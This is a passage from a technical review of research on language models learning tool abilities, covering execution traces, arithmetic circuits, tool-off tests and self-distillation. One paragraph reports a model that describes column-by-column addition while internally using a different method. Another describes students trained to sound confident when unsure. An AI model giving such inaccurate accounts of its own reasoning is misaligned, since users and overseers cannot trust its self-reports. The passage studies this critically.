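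This limit is real but less strict than it seems, because Lin and Xu compare solutions that use the same algorithm, and a model without tools may use a shorter one. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10 million takes 10 million steps in a loop, but only a few with the formula N(N + 1)/2. A trained network can also skip several steps in one pass, with some loss of accuracy.

Lin and Xu also draw on Wu and colleagues' theorem that reward-based training can't lead a model to a solution it had no chance of producing beforehand. Imitation doesn't have this limit, because the teacher supplies solutions the student might never have found.

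### Rewriting SymPy's work as prose

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of such imitation. They used language models to rewrite SymPy calls as worked algebra, then trained a student model on the result. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with SymPy attached, answered 46% of about 25,000 problems correctly, which left 11,600 solutions for training. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already tuned for mathematics. The training changed only about 1% of its parameters.

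When the rewritten algebra still disagreed with SymPy's output after the retries, the pipeline passed the original call and its output to the model that merges the pieces, which had instructions not to mention SymPy or code. Huang and colleagues kept these solutions because one solution can contain up to 15 calls, and discarding every solution with a failed rewrite would have left too few. Some training solutions may therefore contain a correct SymPy result with no algebra leading up to it, or with algebra that the pipeline never checked against SymPy.

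The rewriting model, GPT-4.1-mini, matched SymPy always or nearly always when it factored expressions, evaluated definite integrals or found the degree of a polynomial, and less often when it solved inequalities or systems of linear equations. It had to solve each subproblem itself, so its success rates are the study's closest measure of how well a language model does SymPy's work, though they don't measure how well the student does it.

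Huang and colleagues tested the student without tools, before and after training:

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7.8% | 10.0% | +2.2 |
| Olympiad Bench | 41.2% | 43.1% | +1.9 |
| AMC | 51.2% | 52.4% | +1.2 |
| MATH500 | 82.4% | 78.2% | −4.2 |
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.1% | −4.4 |

The student got better on the three hard contests and worse on the two easier sets. The losses are better supported than the gains. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one extra problem. GSM8K's test set has 1,319, so a loss of 4.4 points is about 58 more wrong answers, far more than chance would explain. The student's error rate on GSM8K's grade-school problems nearly doubled, from 4.5% to 8.9%.

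Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to overcomplication, since the student had learned to plan and define variables where a short calculation would do. Their example suggests a further cause. A pink frog weighs 50 pounds, which is 20 pounds more than a red bird and 10 pounds less than a yellow snake, and the question asks for the total weight of a container with these and two other animals in it. The right answer is 260. The trained student wrote that the *snake* weighs 20 pounds more than the bird, and answered 270. Given that misreading, 270 is the correct total, so a calculator would not have caught the error. The student also copied "blue beetle" as "blue disgosition". These errors look more like some damage to the student's reading and copying than like too much reasoning.

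In their example from Olympiad Bench, the training did help with exact calculation. The problem asks for the area of a region inside a square and outside a circle. Before training, the student simplified √(2 × 256) to 16 and got an area of 256 − 256π, which is negative. After training, it kept the factor it had dropped and got the correct area of 1024 − 256π.

These figures show that the training improved this student in some respects and made it worse in others. They don't show how much of SymPy's ability it acquired, because Huang and colleagues never tested the student with SymPy attached, and their results with the tool come from another model, GPT-4o-mini. A better test would give the student new equations and compare its answers with SymPy's. The figures also don't show that the gains came from SymPy, since a student trained on GPT-4.1-mini's ordinary solutions, written without tools,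 might have improved as much. With only one student, it is also unclear whether a model with less mathematical training would have gained more.

### Learning to predict what a program does

Researchers have run that kind of test for interpreters by asking a model to predict exactly what a program will return. They trained the model on *execution traces*, which record each line a program ran and the values of its variables at that point.

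Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, collected traces from more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions. They trained versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested them on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions. Without this training, the model predicted 37.8% of the functions' outputs correctly. After training, its accuracy depended on how much of the run it wrote out.

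| What the trained model writes | Average steps per program | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The output only | 1 | 49.3% |
| The program's state, skipping up to ten lines at a time | 2.9 | 60.8% |
| The program's state after every line | 8.3 | 73.3% |
| A running list of the variables that changed | 11.8 | 79.7% |

The model that wrote only the output had also trained on correct interpreter results but still got half of these short functions wrong. Most of the improvement came from writing out the steps.

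*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) reports the same pattern at a larger scale. Its model, also called CWM, has 32 billion parameters and trained on traces of more than 120 million functions. In a controlled comparison of smaller models, adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the success rate at fixing bugs in real software barely changed, at 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them. The full CWM model got 58.1% of CruxEval outputs right when it predicted the return value directly and 87.7% when it wrote the whole trace. When it reasoned freely in prose, it reached 94.3% but used more than twice as many tokens.

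Rewriting execution traces as prose also makes them better training data for general reasoning. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 15,000 traces, either exactly as an interpreter recorded them or rewritten as prose by a larger model. Training on the raw traces lowered the model's average score on general reasoning tests in mathematics, coding and science from 56.7% to 36.4%, and its score on one mathematics test from 59.5% to 3.1%. Training on the rewritten traces raised the average to 58.5%. Correct training data can therefore still make a model much worse if the data's form is unlike the answers the model will have to give.

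A language model judged 98.3% of the final answers in the rewritten data to be right, and OpenAI's o3 found no errors in the intermediate steps of 91.5% of 200 samples. The interpreter's traces contained no errors, so the rewriting introduced the errors unless the judgments were mistaken.

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, used the same approach with about 80 million prose descriptions of program runs. They discarded any description whose final output differed from the program's real output. Accuracy on CruxEval rose from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

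### Longer programs

Accuracy per step is much higher than accuracy per program. The model that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained to predict one line at a time got the complete state right in 96.3% of steps on CruxEval. If its errors were independent, it would finish an average run of 8.3 lines without a mistake about 0.963^8.3 = 73% of the time, and the measured figure was 73.3%.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tested the same model on just under 100 functions with nested loops, where runs averaged 73.8 lines, and it predicted 73.1% of the outputs correctly. On the reasoning above, accuracy should fall steeply as programs get longer, to about 6% at 74 lines. The kind of step seems to matter more than the number of steps. Most of the errors on CruxEval came from finding the character at a given position in a string, or from Python's built-in string functions, such as the one that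 tests for title case. The model can't break these operations into smaller steps, whereas more of the work in the nested-loop functions could be split into easy ones.

How the steps were written also mattered more in long runs. A model that repeated every variable after every line scored 78.7% on CruxEval and 64.5% on the nested loops, while one that listed only the changes scored 79.7% and 77.4%.

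The longest runs came from tasks that researchers can make as long as they like. In one, a program counts the steps a Collatz sequence takes to reach 1, where each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by 1. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tried nine starting numbers. The model that gave only the output was right for the four smallest, up to 18, and wrong for the other five, while the line-by-line model was right for eight of the nine.

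The same model also got eight of nine right on a program that runs a four-bit binary counter, including one run with 14,055 correct predictions in a row. If errors were independent, it would need an error rate below about one step in 20,000 to complete a run that long even half the time. But a four-bit counter has only sixteen patterns, so the run repeated a few easy steps many times. In both tasks the model got the largest number, 3,038, right and failed on the second largest, 2,620, so a user who distrusted only the largest input would have missed the error.

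A model that keeps its whole trace in context will eventually run out of context. CWM's context holds about 131,000 tokens, and on CruxEval it writes about 23 tokens for each line that a program runs. At that rate it could trace about 5,700 executed lines, which an interpreter runs in a few milliseconds. The line-by-line model avoids this limit because its input is only the code and the current state, but other software has to carry the state from one prediction to the next.

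### Predictions in place of runs

Maimon and colleagues trained CWM further on contest programs, which are harder than CruxEval's short functions. The model received a reward of 1 for each correct prediction of a program's output and −1 for each wrong one. Its accuracy on programs written for two collections of contest problems rose from 30% and 38% to about 89% on both, so it still got about one prediction in nine wrong.

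They then used such predictions in place of an interpreter. A model writes a program, predicts its output on the example tests in the problem statement, and revises the program if the prediction differs from the expected output. On one of the two collections, 63.2% of the final programs passed a larger set of hidden tests, compared with 60.8% for a model trained to solve the problems without this procedure and 65.3% for the procedure with a real interpreter. The predictions therefore gave about half the benefit of real runs, and the results on the other collection were similar.

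In 10.4% of cases, revision turned a program that failed the hidden tests into one that passed, and in 5.0% it did the reverse. The procedure also depends on the special training. When Maimon and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, the share of problems solved fell by 10.6 percentage points on one collection and 20.1 on the other.

They name complex calculation, such as multiplying large numbers or taking logarithms, as the main limitation of simulated execution. CruxEval excludes arithmetic by design, so the high scores on it are weak evidence of how well these models would replace a calculator.

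A model can go further than an interpreter in judging whether a program will ever stop. Running a program can show that it stops, but no run, however long, can show that it never will. The CodeGen team tested CWM on 230 small programs, half of which run forever. The model was right 37% of the time when it answered immediately, which is worse than guessing, and about 94% of the time when it had room to reason. *CWM* advises caution about this result because real software has hundreds or thousands of loops that stop for each one that doesn't. If one loop in 1,000 never stops, and the model classifies about 94% of each kind correctly, then about 98% of its warnings would be false alarms.

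### How networks add

Researchers can look inside a network to see whether it adds as a calculator does or by another method that gives the same answers on familiar sums. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. They then broke its activity down into *features*, patterns that respond to something recognizable, and traced which features influenced which. Finally, they altered some features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

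For the sum 36 + 59, researchers found two paths working in parallel inside the model. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described adding column by column and carrying, as calculators and schoolchildren do.

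Combining an estimate with the correct last digit gives the exact sum if the estimate is off by less than 5, because only one number that close to the estimate ends in that digit. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, the closest number ending in 5, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. When the last digit is right, any error is a multiple of ten.

The estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, however large the numbers are. That is a precision of 5% for a sum near 100, but one part in 20 million for a sum near 100 million. A network that relied on this method alone would do well on numbers with few digits and fail on longer ones, whereas column addition works the same way at any length.

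Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related method in three open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, somewhat like the hands of a clock. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T, and since

2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T,

the model can add two numbers by adding their angles. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and one with period 100 gives the last two. This fits well with Anthropic's account, in which one path finds the last digit and another the size.

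*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that many individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and other models each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and make a group of possible answers more likely. The models usually answer correctly because the right answer belongs to more of these groups than any other. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and found no single procedure behind the models' arithmetic.

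The three studies used different methods on different models, so the networks may differ less than their descriptions do. All three mostly concern short numbers, and none found the column-by-column procedure that would carry over to long ones. When a trace-trained model such as CWM writes out a program's steps, a reader can see that it follows the program in the right order, but nobody has shown that the circuits behind each addition within a line work like an adder.

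Inspection also covers few cases so far. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph describes one prompt.

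## Experiments: switching the tool off in models trained to call it

Most developers who train a model with a tool want it to call the tool well, but the model may also learn to do some of the tool's work itself. To look for this side effect, researchers can train a model with the tool and then test the same weights with the tool available (*tool-on*) and with it removed (*tool-off*). For comparison, they also need tool-off scores from the model before this training and from a control model that had the same training without the tool.

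Suppose the starting model gets 50% of questions right without the tool. After training with the tool, it gets 70% right with the tool on and 62% with it off, while a control trained without the tool gets 60%. Having the tool available while answering therefore adds 8 points. Training raised the model's accuracy without the tool by 12 points, but it raised the control's by 10, so only the remaining 2 points can come from using the tool in training. If the tool-trained model had instead fallen below 50% with the tool off, training would have made it dependent on the tool.

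The control needs a second training run, which is expensive. A 2-point gap may also be no larger than the difference between two runs with the same training setup.

### Unchanged scores

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write Python for arithmetic and to search Wikipedia. Their method, CARL, rewards only a correct final answer but divides the credit among the steps. A part of the network called the critic estimates the chance of a correct answer before and after each step, and the step's credit is the change in that estimate. A useful search can therefore earn credit even if the model then loses credit for misreading the result.

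After training, Kumar and colleagues removed the tools and compared the models with their starting checkpoints.

| Test without tools | 7B before | 7B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 74.2% | 74.3% | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 91.6% | 91.4% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.7% | 58.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

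They conclude that the training doesn't create dependence on tools. The scores are consistent with that, but these tests could hardly have revealed dependence, because the tools barely affect the scores. GSM8K is the only one of the three tests that calls for a calculator, and the trained 7B model scores about 91.5% on it with or without Python. The scores also don't show that the model learned to do the calculator's arithmetic itself, since even a perfect calculator inside the network wouldn't raise a score that a real one doesn't.

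FinQA, a set of questions about figures in financial reports, would be a better test. Without tools, the starting 7B model failed all five attempts on 91% of the questions. The trained model got 59.3% right with tools. Comparing its score without tools to a control's could show whether it had learned to do any of the calculation itself, provided it was still given the financial figures.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how trained models respond to useless tool output. They took 200 questions that the starting model could answer at least some of the time without help, forced the trained model to call a search tool, and replaced the results. The 7B model got 85.5% right with working search, 83.0% when the search returned nothing, 79.5% when it returned a passage about something else, and 78.0% when it returned garbled text. The 3B model fell from 77.5% to 69.5% in the worst case. Because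 the model could often answer these questions without the tool, the test measures how much bad output distracts it and doesn't cover questions where it needs the tool. None of the useless results contained a plausible wrong answer, which might be harder to ignore.

When the tool returned nothing, the 7B model answered from memory, and about one in six of those answers was wrong. Answering without the tool is convenient in a search assistant, but it would be a fault in a system that relied on the tool to check answers.

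### The same questions with and without tools

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy with the tools on and off, using 6,431 questions about photographs, charts and diagrams. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images, a zoom tool and a Python interpreter. The model first imitated 2,000 example solutions, then had 32 rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They trained three versions, which differed in how many tool calls each tool-using example contained.

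| Calls per tool-using example | Stage | Tool-on | Tool-off | Questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | After imitation | 59.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% |
| One | After reinforcement learning | 67.7% | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| Two or three | After imitation | 47.4% | 62.1% | 58.5% |
| Two or three | After reinforcement learning | 67.7% | 70.6% | 20.8% |
| Four or more | After imitation | 43.5% | 63.5% | 50.6% |
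| Four or more | After reinforcement learning | 66.2% | 68.9% | 5.4% |

Accuracy with the tool switched off rose by 5 to 8 points during reinforcement learning, so the training clearly added some knowledge or skill to the weights. But Hu and colleagues didn't train a version without tools, and practice on the questions alone might have produced the same rise.

After reinforcement learning, the tools made no difference to the one-call version and made the other two slightly worse. The version with four or more calls used a tool on only about 350 of the 6,431 questions, yet it answered about 170 fewer questions correctly with tools available. Either the calls turned correct answers into wrong ones on a large share of those 350 questions, or the tool instructions in the prompt changed its answers to questions on which it made no call.

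Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, devised a way to tell these possibilities apart. They run each checkpoint both ways and divide the difference between tool-on and tool-off accuracy into four parts:

gap = (failures rescued by a call) + (failures rescued without a call) − (successes lost after a call) − (successes lost without a call).

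"Failures" and "successes" refer to the tool-off test, and each part of the gap is a share of all questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with the tool off. With the tool available, it corrects 8 failures by calling the tool and 2 without calling it, but it gets 5 successes wrong after calling the tool and 3 without calling it. The gap is only +2, although 18 answers changed between right and wrong. If the gap later grows to +6, the model may have become better at using the tool, or it may only have stopped getting questions wrong that it could already answer with the tool off.

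Ma and colleagues applied this to two models, at 21 checkpoints each, as they learned to use a crop-and-zoom tool. The six tests included searching for small details in large images. One of the models had not been explicitly trained on such a tool before. Most of the improvement also appeared with the tool switched off. The tool's contribution changed mainly because it did less harm, and the models made little progress in using it to answer questions they would otherwise get wrong. In the paper's words, this training teaches models to "coexist safely with tools rather than master them".

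Better training examples can improve tool use without much change in how the model performs without tools. From the examples with four or more calls, Hu and colleagues kept those with the most reasoning before each call. They also included some that used no tools, for 320 examples in all. After the same reinforcement learning, the new version scored 69.8% tool-on and 68.6% tool-off. The version trained on all 2,000 examples had almost the same tool-off score (68.9%), but tools helped the new version slightly on all five of the test's benchmarks.

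They also had a language model judge samples of the calls. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, it judged that the version trained on all the examples correctly used only 41.9% of the results its code successfully returned, compared with 71.3% for the version trained on the selected examples. If the judge is right, the first version often misread or misapplied results the interpreter had computed correctly.

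### Longer computations

Images are a poor test of exact computation. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a task in which the question contains everything the model needs and only the amount of computation varies. ("OOD" stands for *out-of-distribution*, which describes questions that differ in kind, length or difficulty from those in training.) A hidden formula takes a row of 0s and 1s, adds up a list of terms, and returns 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Each term has its own switch in the row. When the switch is on, the term equals 1 if three particular bits, out of twelve, are all 1. The model is given the first g terms and 32 rows with their results, and must name the three bits in the next term. With 220 possible choices, a guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

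To find the answer, a solver calculates what the known terms contribute to each row and removes it, leaving the value of the new term. The three bits in the answer must all be 1 in every row where the new term is 1. About half the known terms are switched on in a typical row, so a solver that uses all 32 rows must evaluate about 500 terms when g is 31 and about 4,100 when g is 255. Each evaluation is trivial, but a single mistake flips the new term's calculated value for that row.

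Koplow and colleagues gave the task to two strong commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code.

| Known terms (depth g) | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

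Server errors ended another four of Sol's requests at the greatest depth. Counting them as failures lowers its score with code to 88%, which is still far above 1%.

The researchers didn't train either model on the task before testing it, so the figures can't show what tool training puts into the weights. They do show that a test with short computations can be misleading. Removing Python made almost no difference to Kumar's model on GSM8K, but here removing code execution takes strong models from nearly perfect to nearly useless.

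A further experiment tested whether models that had a working method could carry it out without the tool. Two smaller open models, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter "thinking" versions of Qwen3, first solved a step at depth 31 by writing and running code. Koplow and colleagues kept that exchange in the models' context, including the successful program and its output. They then told the models that they could no longer run code, gave them new rows, and asked for the next term. Neither model did better than guessing. The smaller one was right 0.2% of the time at first and 0% after three chances to revise, and the larger one stayed at 0.4%.

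A student that learned to write the right program but not to execute it would presumably fail in the same way. The work on execution traces showed that training can also teach a model to execute a program itself, but the models in this experiment had no such training.

### Models that stop calling the tool

Methods such as AdaTIR reduce tool calls by penalizing them. Hu and colleagues used no such penalty, but the model trained on examples with four or more calls still almost stopped using its tools. In a run extended to 64 rounds, the share of questions with a tool call fell from 59.8% at the start to 12.3% after 8 rounds, 2.1% after 32 and 0.12% after 64.

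They explain the decline with an idealized model of the training. For one question, let I be the share of attempts that call a tool, C the share of those attempts that end in a correct answer, and D the share of attempts without a call that do. Because the reward favours successful attempts, I changes at the rate

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D).

Calls therefore become rarer whenever attempts with a call succeed less often than attempts without one. This can happen even with a sound tool, if the model uses it badly early on. A call that only confirms a correct answer doesn't make success more likely, so rewarding correct answers gives the model no reason to keep checking them.

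The equation doesn't predict that calls disappear, though. Suppose a model calls a tool in 60% of its attempts at a question, and is right in 30% of the attempts with a call and 60% of those without. Then 18% of all attempts are initially right with a call and 24% are right without one. Training removes the wrong attempts but keeps the right ones in the same proportion, so the call rate I falls from 60% to 18/42, or about 43%, and stays there. The fall to 0.12% must have a further cause. A likely one is that all questions share the same weights in a real network, so a habit of answering directly can spread from one question to the next. The equation leaves this out because it treats every question separately.

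The decline can also reverse. In the version trained on the 320 selected examples, the share of questions on which the model called the tool fell from 58.5% to 2.9% after 16 rounds, then rose to 19.1% by round 64.

Kumar's model dropped calls more selectively. On search questions that the starting model could answer without tools at least once in five attempts, the trained 7B model called a tool 38.6% of the time and had an accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 82.6% and 77.2% for a model trained with a standard method. This avoids many unnecessary searches, but the critic's confidence can't replace a check. Training gives the model the least reason to call a tool on questions where the critic puts the chance of success above 90%, and the model got 8.2% of them wrong.

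### Whether early tool use leaves anything behind

A model that has stopped calling its tool might still have learned from its earlier calls. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested this with Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to zoom into images. They trained it further on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in three-dimensional space, rewarding only correct answers. Early in training, the model used zoom in about 20% of its attempts. By step 80 the figure had fallen to about 2%, although nobody had told the model to stop, and its accuracy on a 5,250-question test had risen to 59.2%.

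Attempts with a tool call are longer, and this kind of training can favour short attempts. Tool use collapsed even though Kim and colleagues had taken steps against that bias, including leaving attempts that ran over the limit out of the training signal instead of counting them as failures.

They then repeated the training with zooming forbidden throughout, and this second model reached 58.1%. They conclude that early zooming acted as "scaffolding", a temporary support that improved the model's reasoning and that the model could later do without.

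This comparison nearly isolates the tool's contribution to training, but the control is imperfect. Both runs began from Mini-o3, which had already learned with the tool, so the 1.1 points can reflect only the last stage of training. The ban also stopped the model from writing the marker it had previously learned to use to start a zoom, and that disruption may have caused some of the loss. The first model could still zoom during its test, though it rarely did.

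Chance is another possible explanation. When Hu and colleagues repeated one of their set-ups with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the final accuracy was 1.08 points. Their model and task were different, but this result suggests that two runs can easily differ by a point by chance.

Other results in the same study suggest that any benefit from zooming came more from variety in the model's attempts than from the tool's output. Rewarding the model for zooming kept it zooming but improved accuracy only marginally. Adding a term to the training objective that favours varied attempts gave the best accuracy, and tool use still declined. If early zooming helped mainly by making the attempts more varied, the model has learned to reason better about scenes without learning to do what the tool does.

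Kim's conclusion and Ma's finding that the tool accounts for little of the improvement can both be true, because the studies make different comparisons. Ma and colleagues compare each checkpoint with the tool on and off, while Kim and colleagues compare two training runs. If a model gains 10 points with the tool off, Ma's method counts all 10 as the model's own ability, even if one of them came from practice with the tool.

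The difference in tasks doesn't explain the disagreement. Zooming should matter more in Ma's searches for small details than in Kim's questions about the layout of a scene, so we would expect the opposite pattern. The results would really conflict if models trained without the tool did just as well on Ma's tests with the tool off, but even then an effect of 1.1 points would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

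Training students in matched pairs, one with a tool and one without, could settle the matter. In *From Collaboration to Capability*, Nie, Wang and Liu (2026) trained two such pairs as baselines for their own method, using students with 1.7 billion parameters. In one pair, each student learned from feedback on its own attempts. However, only the student without Python trained in a mode that writes out long reasoning before answering, so a difference between them could come from the mode. The other pair is a closer match, since both students learned from the same teacher's correct solutions to the same problems. But one of them can still use Python during the test, so any difference combines the effect of training on the weights with the effect of using the tool to answer.

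The main experiment of Nie and colleagues removes a different kind of help, access to larger language models. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to consult them while solving contest mathematics. It scored 46.2% with their help and 37.7% without it. Further training on complete records of successful consultations raised the unassisted score to 44.2%, recovering about three quarters of the difference. The model had learned to do much of the larger models' work, but it still used Python to run its code throughout.

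## Experiments: verified solutions seen only by the teacher

In the tool-off experiments, the model used its tool in training before researchers took it away. In self-distillation, only the teacher, a copy of the student model, sees the verified solution or the tool's output. Even when that information is always correct, the student can become less accurate and stop expressing the doubts that lead a model to recheck its work.

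### How the loss works

As Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, the student first reads the question x and writes an attempt. The teacher then reads the question, the solution s and the student's attempt, but writes nothing itself. At each position t in the attempt, both copies assign a probability to every token that could come next. If hₜ is the part of the attempt before position t, and T is the attempt's length, the loss is

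L = (1/T) · Σₜ KL( p(· | x, s, hₜ) ‖ p(· | x, hₜ) ).

Here KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where the sum is over all tokens v. It measures how far the student's prediction q is from the teacher's prediction p, and is zero when the two are identical.

Suppose the student has written "3 × 4 =" and gives 12 and 14 a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. Training raises the student's probability of 12 and lowers that of 14.

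Two versions of the method appear in most of the experiments. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) gives the teacher a worked solution. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) gives it feedback, such as the error message from a failed run, or a successful attempt by the student at the same problem. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts. Some versions swap the two distributions in the divergence.

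The loss is attractive because it gives the student a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score per attempt. In its first experiments, OPSD worked at least as well with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per question as GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, did with eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

### What an uninformed student can learn

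The student can't see which solution the teacher has. If several solutions fit what the student can see, the loss pulls it toward the average of the teacher's predictions. Write pₛ for the teacher's prediction when it sees solution s, and p̄ for the average of these predictions, weighted by how likely each solution is given the visible text. The student's expected loss for a prediction q is then

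Σₛ P(s | x, h) · KL( pₛ ‖ q ) = constant − Σᵥ p̄(v) log q(v),

which is smallest when q = p̄. If half the teachers are certain of 12 and the other half are certain of 14, the best the student can do is give each a probability of 0.5.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert's choices, without knowing what the expert knew, sees each box chosen half the time, so it opens one at random and finds the prize half the time. Because the opened box contained the prize in every record, the model also wrongly learns to predict a prize with certainty once it has picked a box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own guess as evidence about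 the world.

A student can acquire the same delusion from solutions written by a teacher that had already seen the answer. Confident steps in those solutions are nearly always correct, so the student learns to treat its own confident steps as correct.

Training on the student's own attempts should reduce this problem. When the student opens the wrong box, a teacher who knows where the prize is predicts a frog, and over many attempts the student learns that either outcome is equally likely. But the student can still learn to sound confident when it is unsure of the answer, because it learns the average of its teachers' writing. Teachers with different solutions disagree about the answer, but they all write confidently and seldom stop to check.

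*PAST* (2026) proves that, in an extreme case, a perfect teacher can teach the student nothing. In its example, a model writes T bits and passes only if they are all the same. A student that writes random bits passes with probability 2¹⁻ᵀ, or about 0.2% when T is 10. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished attempt and predicts that bit at every position, so it would always pass if it wrote its own answer. The student cannot see that bit in advance. Averaged over attempts, the teacher predicts 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which matches the student's existing behaviour, so training changes nothing. The student could pass every time by repeating its first bit, and a reward for passing would favour that strategy. The task is artificial, since a real teacher's hint rarely contains the student's own future text.

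Zhu and colleagues apply the averaging argument to real models in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (2026). According to Qiu and Agarwal (*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, 2026), Zhu and colleagues attribute failures of self-distillation in mathematics to this average, which lacks the problem-specific information the student would need at test time.

In arithmetic the question determines the answer, but the averaging problem remains wherever the student can't do the computation, which is also where the checker mattered most. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion matters less when the visible information is rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. A student that can multiply therefore has nothing to average over. But a student that can't work out the fifth digit of a product can't tell questions where that digit is 3 from those where it is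 7. Its best prediction is then close to 10% for each digit, even though its teacher is always certain.

### The loss of expressed doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Kim, Tan and Kim of the zooming experiments, measured how hints change the way a model writes in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted how often it used ten words that tend to mark uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

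| What the model saw besides the question | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its preliminary reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The number of uncertainty words fell partly because the responses were shorter. But their frequency also fell, from about 14 to about 5 per 1,000 tokens between the first row and the last.

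A model that is given the answer has little reason to express doubt in its response. This becomes a problem when a student model learns to write the same way without being given the answer. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 800 correct responses it had written without help, and another on 800 correct responses written with access to the full solution. They then tested both copies without hints.

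| Test | Before training | Trained on unguided responses | Trained on guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

All the training responses were correct, so wrong answers can't explain the losses. Training on the unguided responses did little harm, so training on 800 examples was probably not damaging in itself. But the guided responses were also much shorter, averaging about 2,000 tokens compared with about 12,000 for the unguided ones. The second copy may have done worse because it learned to stop early, because it learned not to question its steps, or both.

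These students imitated finished responses, as in the prize-or-frog records. Kim and colleagues also tried the on-policy loss with the teacher's weights fixed. When the teacher was given the full solution, accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO slightly improved both. Accuracy fell less when the teacher was given the solution without its preliminary reasoning. Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's made the results worse, because each model became more confident by learning from the other.

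To test whether losing the ten words expressing doubt causes harm, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO but gave each word a negative training signal wherever it appeared, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. The researchers suggest the effect was smaller because their list doesn't include every way of expressing doubt.

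This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the use of the words and accuracy changed with it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of doubt, because the penalty also shortened the responses and removed "check" and "actually" from sentences where they may have served other purposes. A control that penalised equally common words unrelated to doubt would help separate these explanations.

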